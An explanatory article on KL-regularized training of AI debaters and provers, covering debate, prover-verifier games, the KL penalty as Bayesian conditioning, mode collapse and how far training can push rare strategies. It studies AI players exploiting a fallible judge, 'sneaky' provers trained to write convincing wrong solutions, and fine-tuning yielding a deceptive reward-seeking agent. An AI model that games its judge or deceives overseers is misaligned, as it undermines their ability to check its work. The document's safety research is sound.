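# KL-regularized training of debaters and provers as conditioning a pretrained model

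## Oversight games, the pretrained model and the KL penalty

In KL-regularized training of debaters and provers, language models learn to argue or prove claims to a weaker checker, while a penalty keeps them close to the model they started from. This combines two lines of work. AI safety researchers have turned the supervision of capable models into a game, so that a person or a small model can judge answers that are too hard to check directly. Developers who fine-tune language models have long subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model's distribution of text.

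### Why supervise a model through a game

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A program can score arithmetic by checking the answer. For a summary or a piece of advice, developers ask people which of several responses they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

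Both routes fail when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ordered tasks by how hard they are for a person to judge. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot demonstrate others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but they can recognise success. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find, so Irving and his co-authors proposed helping the supervisor with a second AI system whose reward depends on finding them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI systems that do research inside an AI company. People may be unable to check this research efficiently, but another equally capable system might still expose a false result.

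A developer can use the previous generation of model, instead of a person, to judge the next one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider this a natural path for AI development. The judge is then weaker than the models it judges.

### The rules of debate

In the original form of debate, two models see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing left that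 would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not a full list of considerations about the two places.

For example, suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are up to some enormous number N. The debater must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, and so on, until the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime. A weak judge can therefore settle the dispute with some addition and one primality check, instead of testing every number up to N.

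The scheme depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues state explicitly and treat as an empirical matter, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If it holds, they hope three further things are true. First, in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, training a model against itself can come close to such an equilibrium. Third, debaters that reach one will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

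Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train on an asymmetric form of debate. A proposer writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. A critic, which is the same model under a different prompt, writes an objection, with a limit of 50 to 150 words depending on the run. The judge, a smaller model with frozen weights, then votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets 1 − r. If the proposer wins six votes, for example, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both players may reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. In a longer variant, the proposer also writes a rebuttal.

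One of their debates asked for the minimum of EF given E + F = 8, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x for positive numbers x, y and z, and F is the sum of the reciprocals of those three ratios. The proposer noted that the ratios are the roots of a cubic equation and looked for the smallest E for which all three roots are positive. But it only required the cubic's derivative to have real roots, which is a weaker condition. At the E it picked, the cubic has a single real root, so no x, y and z produce that value. The proposer's answer was (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86, while the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. An error of less than one percent is easy to accept at the end of a fluent derivation. The critic explained in a few sentences why the value was unattainable, and the judge ruled against the proposer.

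How much debate helps seems to depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy to 57.6%, from 41.3% based on their prior beliefs, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer produced no such gain. With language models as judges, none of the multi-judge protocols significantly improved the group's accuracy, regardless of the number of judges. This complicates training because human time is scarce, and Irving and colleagues already expected that models trained to predict human verdicts would have to judge most debates.

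### One round of a prover-verifier game

A prover-verifier game trains the verifier as well as the prover. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran one at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school word problems with known answers. The prover came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a much smaller related model, a thousandth of the prover's size in one typical pairing.

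Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. Its training data is half correct and half incorrect solutions, written by the initial prover and by provers from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the frozen verifier. For each problem, the prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. Both roles earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

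The reward that worked best gives −1 to any solution scoring at or below its batch average, whatever the prover's role. A solution scoring above the average gets the difference between its score and the average, positive if its correctness fits the role and negative if it doesn't. For the next round, both models go back to their initial weights, and solutions from the new provers are added to the verifier's training data.

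Success requires completeness, which means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution that the verifier accepts. It also requires soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write. Kirchner and colleagues settle for approximate versions of both, since no neural network will meet them perfectly. A later variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the prover's work between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check.

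The trainer needs an answer key to compute the prover's reward above, which depends partly on it. In debate as Kenton and colleagues run it, the judge alone decides the verdict, so they use the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

### Policies and nats

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, and this distribution is the policy, π, that reinforcement learning adjusts. The reference policy, π₀, also called the prior, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. They seldom start from one that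 has only been pretrained.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72.

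Suppose that on some problem the reference policy has two possible outcomes, a sound proof with probability 0.2 and a flawed one with probability 0.8. Training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Sound proofs are now three times as likely (ln 3 ≈ 1.10) and flawed ones half as likely (ln ½ ≈ −0.69), so the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.38 nats. For a policy that wrote only sound proofs, the divergence would be ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. It would be 6.91 nats if the reference policy wrote a sound proof only once in a thousand attempts, and infinite if it never wrote one.

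The KL divergence is averaged over the trained policy's own responses, so it is asymmetric. Dropping responses that held four fifths of the reference policy's probability, and rescaling the rest proportionally, gives a divergence of only 1.61 nats. The divergence is much larger if the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never produced. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so in practice the trainer samples responses from the current policy, runs the frozen reference model on the same text, and subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's.

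### The penalized objective and where it came from

KL-regularized training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. If a sound proof earns 1 and a flawed one 0, the two-outcome example comes out as follows.

| Probability of a sound proof | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 0.1 |
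|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference policy) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

With the largest KL coefficient, the big shift to 0.6 gains barely more reward than it loses to the penalty, and the shift to certainty loses more than it gains. With the smallest coefficient, the shift to certainty is the best of the three.

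The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying near some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to pretrained sequence models that generated melodies and molecules. For melodies, they trained a network on existing tunes, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while a frozen copy supplied the prior. They used the prior because they distrusted the reward, since a handful of hand-written rules doesn't capture what makes a melody good and the data contain much of the rest. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, extended the method to chatbots trained on recorded conversations. They split the penalty into a part that favours realistic text and a part that preserves variety, since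 dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

In the same year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) combined the penalty with human judgments. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained against that reward model. The labelers judged style, for instance whether a continuation was positive and happy, and the trainers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the samples turned to gibberish. The penalty's other main purpose was to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were reliable, because a model trained on one kind of text can misjudge another. This second purpose carries over directly to a game with a fallible judge, where a player may gain reward by exploiting the judge's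 errors (reward hacking).

Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments they therefore fixed a KL budget and adjusted β during training, raising it slightly when the policy's divergence was over the budget and lowering it slightly when it was under. The budgets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, on continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model.

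Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward, because without it the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They show that training with the penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the reference policy. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalize KL divergence from a reference policy. Kirchner and colleagues trained their provers with a small KL penalty.

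### Players who cannot adopt any strategy they like

The theorems behind these games assume players less constrained than KL-regularized models. Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the question. Deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem. A judge who can only check a single submitted answer is limited to problems in NP, a class believed to be much smaller. But the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy.

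Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness correspond to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the provers respond as well as possible. Their provers may be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, and they acknowledge that real language models don't fit this assumption because they are probabilistic and cover only some of those mappings. The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues also needs training to reach an equilibrium, in this case an approximate global one. It further needs evidence that the debaters have tried every highly rewarded strategy, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get robust evidence of this.

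A KL-penalized player starts from the reference policy π₀ and loses reward for moving away from it. Suppose one particular argument would expose a lie, and π₀ would produce it once in a trillion attempts. An ideal player makes the argument. For a penalized player, making it every time means a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from π₀. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 2.8, which a verdict worth at most 1 cannot offset. A bizarre string that fools the judge incurs the same penalty if it is equally unlikely under π₀, because the penalty doesn't depend on honesty. It can put either the trick or the refutation out of reach, depending on how likely π₀ was to produce each. The theorems don't settle whether two players under such a penalty would still end up telling the truth.

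## Write down the distribution that training aims at

The effect of a KL penalty on a debater is easiest to work out when the opponent and judge stay the same. Each response y to a given prompt then has a fixed average reward r(y), and the penalized objective has a single best policy, the target distribution π*. We get π* by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

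### From the penalized reward to the target

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), so one can move it inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The product in the inner brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

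π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put Z · π*(y) in place of the product and take Z out of the logarithm:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only policy that reaches the maximum, β · ln Z. Any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Raising J is therefore the same as lowering KL(π ‖ π*), which measures how far the policy is from the target. The penalty uses a different divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

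Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. A likelihood can't exceed one, but adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so one can shift bounded rewards until none is positive. In their derivation, exp(r(y)) is the probability of some yes-or-no event given the response y. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1, π* is π₀ conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

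They use this to separate two jobs, which they call modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing a target that describes the desired behaviour. Inference means producing samples from that target, and reinforcement learning is only one way to do it. A training run can therefore fail because the target was wrong or because the policy never got close to it.

### Accept, reject and the strength of the update

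Suppose the judge gives each response a fixed verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and accepts a fraction A of what the reference policy writes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works through this case. Then Z = (1 − A) + A · exp(1/β), and the judge accepts a fraction A · exp(1/β) / Z of what the target distribution produces. As β goes to zero, that fraction goes to one, and the probability of each accepted response goes to π₀(y)/A. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance, which is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every rejected response.

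Conditioning the reference policy π₀ on the judge's acceptance multiplies the probability of every accepted response by 1/A, where A is the probability that the judge accepts a response from π₀. The conditioned policy's KL divergence from π₀ is therefore −ln A, the smallest of any policy whose responses the judge always accepts. For any such policy q, KL(q ‖ π₀) equals −ln A plus the KL divergence of q from the conditioned policy, which is zero only if q is the conditioned policy.

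Letting the KL penalty shrink toward zero gives a different result from removing it. At β = 0, every policy that always wins has the same score, so a policy that recites one memorized argument ties with one that keeps all the variety of the reference model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers of reasoning models set β to zero. Their objective therefore does not favour the conditioned policy over one that recites a single argument.

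A larger β gives a weaker update, but the same β can change one model more than another because its effect also depends on A, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that the judge accepts. Dymetman calculates that aiming for 90% acceptance requires β ≈ 0.23 if A is 10% and β ≈ 0.45 if A is 50%. If A is already 90%, no update is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman suggests estimating A by running the judge on a batch of reference samples, then computing β from A and the desired acceptance rate.

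Judges are often inconsistent, so the reward has to be chosen with more care. Suppose a judge accepts one argument 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. Conditioning on a single acceptance multiplies the odds of the better argument by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. But if the reward is the share of votes, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, then training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. With β near zero, almost all the probability goes to the arguments with the highest acceptance rate. To get an ordinary Bayesian update from a noisy verdict, a trainer can use the logarithm of the acceptance probability as the reward and set β to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends logarithmic rewards like this, or at least bounded ones, which limit the size of the update.

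### Equal-reward odds, and a judge who can be misled

Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another cancels Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as under the reference policy, for every β. So when the judge rewards two arguments equally, the prior alone determines their relative frequency.

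For example, suppose the reference policy answers a question with four kinds of argument, each either sound or misleading and either convincing to the judge or not. The judge accepts both convincing kinds, which have probabilities 0.10 and 0.02, so A = 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

| | Sound, convincing | Misleading, convincing | Sound, unconvincing | Misleading, unconvincing | All sound | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
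| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Conditioning on acceptance | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 2.12 |

In every row, sound arguments outnumber misleading ones by 5 to 1 among the convincing responses. With β = 0.1, the target is almost the same as exact conditioning. With β = 0.5, the target scores 0.28, while exact conditioning would score 1 − 0.5 × 2.12 = −0.06, which is worse than the pretrained model's 0.12.

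The sound share rises here from 0.70 to 0.83, but this result depends on how often the reference policy produces misleading, convincing arguments. If their probability were 0.05 instead of 0.02, and that of misleading, unconvincing arguments were 0.25 instead of 0.28, 70% of the reference policy's arguments would still be sound. But the accepted arguments would then have probability 0.10 of being sound and 0.05 of being misleading before renormalization, so conditioning on acceptance would lower the sound share to 0.67. Training would make the model slightly less honest, even though the judge would still accept twice as many sound arguments as misleading ones.

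What matters is the acceptance rate within each group. The judge accepts 0.10 out of 0.70, or 14%, of the sound arguments. It accepts 7% of the misleading ones in the original example and 17% in the altered one. Writing s and m for the acceptance rates of sound and misleading arguments, and k for exp(1/β) − 1, training changes the odds of sound to misleading by the factor

(1 + k · s) / (1 + k · m)

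The factor exceeds 1 only if s exceeds m, so honesty rises only if the judge accepts sound arguments at a higher rate than misleading ones. Lowering β makes the change larger but never reverses it.

These rates depend on the model as much as on the judge. A model whose sound arguments are clumsy and whose misleading ones are polished could fail the condition even with a fairly good judge. The critic in a debate is meant to lower m.

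### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The derivation describes an ideal result, and real training may not produce anything like it. Hubinger and colleagues addressed this question with the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world as seen through its training data. A prompt conditions the predictor on some text having appeared. Reinforcement learning might condition it on something less direct, such as "the text that follows meets these criteria". The hypothesis is that a model fine-tuned by RLHF is still a predictor, now implementing some particular conditional of its pretrained distribution, and has not become, for instance, an agent that pursues reward.

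Whether the model is a predictor or an agent changes what a developer can do. With a predictor, the developer can look for a conditional distribution that is safe to sample from and choose a reward that selects it. An agent might keep pursuing its own objective, perhaps deceptively, whichever distribution the developer intended.

Hubinger and colleagues called the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". They argued that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. But they treated a theorem about the limit of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and they described two ways in which fine-tuning could produce an agent instead. First, a predictor of human text needs machinery for modelling people who pursue goals, and gradient descent might keep that machinery, connect it directly to the model's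 outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, the right conditional might be complicated to encode, while an agent with a simple goal can work out for itself what earns reward, so training might favour the agent because it is simpler. They thought that a KL penalty, or mixing in some pretraining, could help against the first danger by forcing the model to remain a general predictor.

They also did not claim that a developer would know which conditional a reward selects. This is straightforward when an image model is rewarded for a cat in the frame. But rewarding a language model for helpfulness could select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the reward. A predictor can also only be conditioned on observations. A developer can condition it on a camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on the diamond being there. In debate,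 the judge's acceptance is the observation and the soundness of the argument is the hidden fact. One sixth of the conditioned policy in the example is still misleading because the judge can accept misleading arguments.

The theorem also covers only the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, so two networks could match π* equally well on those prompts and still behave differently on others. And it holds for any reference policy, even one that isn't a predictive model. Training usually starts from an instruction-following model, in which case the target is a conditional of that model, which may no longer predict human text faithfully.

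### Does the policy have to keep its variety?

Some researchers object that conditioning is the wrong picture of an optimizer. A predictor that has learned three ways to open a proof keeps using all three, whereas an optimizer gains nothing by using the two that win less often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward term pushes the policy towards a few outcomes. The KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, so the trainer has to tune the balance between the two. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy assigns to that outcome. Without a KL penalty, the policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and adding the penalty pulls it towards the reference policy.

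As a description of unpenalized training, the objection is right. The penalty, however, changes what the optimizer is optimizing. Of the two parts into which Jaques and colleagues split it, the one that preserves variety is the policy's entropy, H(π):

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · ln π₀(y)

The penalized objective therefore rewards variety, just enough that its exact optimum is the conditioned distribution. Korbak and colleagues also use empirical results to argue that RLHF works because it fits a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Reinforcement learning without a penalty produces degenerate text, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF.

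Variety can matter even when the goal is a correct proof. Korbak and colleagues concede that for a task such as translation the single best output may be all that matters, but they argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. In a debate, variety also lets a critic practice against more than one style of argument.

### A fit that keeps only part of the target

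Even with the right target, a trained network may end up far from it. Training minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which rises only slightly when the policy drops some of the accepted responses, as the penalty does. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses, so it rises sharply if the policy leaves any of them out.

If the network could represent π* exactly, both directions would have the same minimum. Dymetman shows what can happen when it can't, using a model small enough to compute exactly. The responses are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first.

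At β = 0.2, the best policy that Dymetman's optimizer found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a model can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six valid sequences with a different middle token hold about 49% of the conditioned distribution, but the policy gave them almost no probability. Lowering β was meant to bring the policy closer to exact conditioning, but it made the policy less like the conditioned model. A real network can also memorize one winning answer easily, but to reproduce the right proportions of all winning answers, it must coordinate its choices at every branch of the text.

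A more flexible network doesn't fully prevent collapse. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target, training at small β still collapsed because the pull towards high acceptance was so strong early on. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, which is a reason to lower β in stages.

Several groups change the divergence instead. *The Choice of Divergence* and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (both 2026) also attribute the loss of variety in RLVR to reverse KL, and the second approximates forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues write down the conditioned policy as an explicit target and fit it with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL as α goes from 0 to 1. They tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. High α gave the best chance of proving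 a theorem in one attempt, while low α gave the best chance of proving it at least once in 256 attempts, better than any earlier method they compared.

Training for coverage can leave a policy with a low pass rate. In Dymetman's small model, the policy with the lowest forward KL passes the verifier only 39% of the time, scarcely better than the untrained model. Frequent failure is acceptable for a prover that searches for rare proofs and has a reliable checker, but not for a debater that gets one chance in front of a judge.

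Reversing the KL direction in the penalty, rather than in the fit, changes the target distribution. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a penalty of β · KL(π₀ ‖ π) has the optimum β · π₀(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal reward still have the same relative odds as under the reference policy π₀, so this penalty doesn't bring back responses that π₀ rarely wrote.

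One can also sample from the target without training the policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose weights are inaccessible. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained model to predict how much more reward each will earn, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. If the predictions are accurate, the results approach samples from π* as the number of attempts grows. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It avoids fitting a network to the target, but it has to run the extra attempts every time it is used.

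### A target that is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make a more basic objection in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026). They argue that collapse can occur even when training reaches its optimum exactly, because the usual settings specify a target distribution with little variety. Changing the training algorithm or running it for longer would then bring the policy closer to a collapsed distribution.

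Their argument rests on the ratio formula above, in which differences in reward enter exponentially. In a debate with eight votes, an average lead of one vote multiplies a response's odds over the other response by about 3.5 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularization, the same lead multiplies the odds by more than 10⁵⁴, so in effect only one response is left. The target can also be narrow when rewards are equal. If two proofs are both correct and the reference policy wrote one of them a thousand times as often, that proof is still a thousand times as likely in the target, however low β is.

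*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the policy cannot collapse because the optimum gives every response some probability. The two papers mean different things by collapse. At β = 0.001, a response that the judge rejects keeps a positive probability, but its probability relative to an accepted response shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would never be sampled in practice. For practical purposes GX-Chen and colleagues are right, although by their argument collapse depends on the settings. For example, in the four-way case at β = 0.5, the target is more evenly spread than the reference policy.

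Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's bias carries over to the trained model even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, while the reference model says "apples" 90% of the time. With the matching log-preferences as reward and β = 1, the target says "apples" about 95% of the time, because it multiplies the people's odds by the model's. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which makes the optimum match the 70 to 30 split. On two language models, this cut the divergence from the preferred distribution by 29% and 41% compared with standard RLHF. To make the method work on text, they had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural language, a constraint the KL penalty otherwise provides.

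GX-Chen and colleagues remedy this by changing the rewards while keeping the penalty. They choose an anchor, a good response that the reference policy writes often, and give rarer good responses a bonus. By the ratio formula, a response a thousand times rarer than the anchor needs a bonus of β · ln 1000, or 0.69 at β = 0.1, to become equally likely. The new target gives all good responses equal probability and stays near the reference policy where there are no good responses. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, diversity improved without a loss of quality.

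That suits a task where a program reliably identifies the good responses. When the judge can be misled, a "good" response is only one that the judge accepts. If each of the four kinds of argument in the earlier example were a single response, the bonus would make the misleading, convincing one as likely as the sound, convincing one. This would erase the sound argument's 5 to 1 advantage, which came entirely from the prior.

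## Work out which strategies the budget can reach

A sound argument's higher probability under the reference policy helps only if training can't make a rare trick more likely than it. How much training can raise a rare strategy's probability depends on how the trainer limits the policy's movement. "KL budget" may refer to a cap on the average KL divergence, to the number n in best-of-n sampling, or to the divergence that results from a fixed β. Even at the same number of nats, a strategy can be within reach under one of these limits and far out of reach under another.

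A strategy here is any set of responses with something in common, such as proofs by induction or arguments that flatter the judge. Its base probability p is the chance that a response sampled from the reference policy belongs to the set.

### A cap on the average

Suppose the trainer only requires that the KL divergence from the reference policy stay at or below K nats. The cheapest way to raise a strategy's probability from p to q is to scale up all its responses by one factor and scale down all other responses by another. The divergence is then

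q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Setting this equal to K gives the highest q within the cap. Using the strategy every time requires ln(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million strategy. But 2 nats are enough to use it about 18% of the time, and 5 nats about 41%.

These figures are high because the cap applies to the average log-ratio over the policy's responses. At 2 nats, the policy makes the rare responses about 180,000 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 12.1. The other 82% of its responses become slightly less likely, with a log-ratio of −0.2, which brings the average to 2. Making a strategy ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the KL needed to use it every time, so a one-in-a-billion strategy can still reach 11% on a budget of 2 nats.

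### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Papers often gave the resulting KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely repeat a response, which is usual for long texts.

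For n = 20 the formula gives 2.05 nats, about the same as the smaller budget above. But best-of-20 can't select a strategy that doesn't appear in any of the 20 draws. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n · p. Best-of-20 therefore selects a one-in-a-million strategy with probability at most 0.002%, compared with 18% under the average cap. It would take about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing the strategy at least once.

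Researchers commonly compare training methods by plotting reward against KL divergence. Best-of-20 and a policy trained to 2 nats have the same horizontal position on such a plot, even though one could use a trick thousands of times as often as the other. A developer who rehearses a debate with best-of-n should therefore not assume that a trained policy at the same KL would use a trick about as often.

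### A fixed β

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, and the policy moves away from the pretrained model as long as the reward gained exceeds the penalty added. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target distribution multiplies the odds of any strategy by at most exp(1/β). For a one-in-a-million strategy to reach even odds, exp(1/β) must be at least about a million, so β must be at most about 0.07. The strategy's share changes sharply near that value. If it always wins and everything else always loses, its share is 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

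| Base probability | Average cap of 2 nats | Average cap of 5 nats | Best-of-20 | β = 0.1, all else scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 100% | 88% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 80% | 2% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 18% | 41% | 0.002% | 2% |
| 1 in a billion | 11% | 27% | 0.000002% | 0.002% |

The last column is the most favourable case for the rare strategy. If ordinary arguments all win 60% of the votes, the strategy's advantage is only 0.4, and β has to fall to about 0.03 before the strategy reaches even odds.

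Ordinary arguments that win outright restrict it much more. Suppose the judge fully accepts a fraction A of the reference policy's responses. The normalizing sum Z is then at least A · exp(1/β), so the target can't multiply any response's probability by more than 1/A, however small β is. In the earlier example with A = 0.12, a one-in-a-million trick can reach a probability of at most 0.0008%. With bounded rewards, a rare trick can become dominant only on questions where the common arguments usually lose.

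### Scores without a ceiling

This protection disappears if a response can score far above an ordinary win. Suppose ordinary convincing answers have base probability 0.12 and score 1, and unconvincing ones score 0. At β = 0.2, convincing answers make up 95% of the target. Now add a nonsense response with base probability 10⁻⁹ that the judge, because of a flaw, scores at 5. Its weight is 10⁻⁹ · exp(25), or about 72, while the convincing answers together have weight 0.12 · exp(5), or about 18. The nonsense response now makes up 79% of the target, and the convincing answers fall to 20%.

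If the score had been capped at 1, the nonsense response's share would have been less than one in a hundred million. The reward Kenton and colleagues use is a fraction of votes, so it can't exceed 1. A learned reward model that can output any real number has no such cap, so the size of its rarest errors matters.

### Quantilizers

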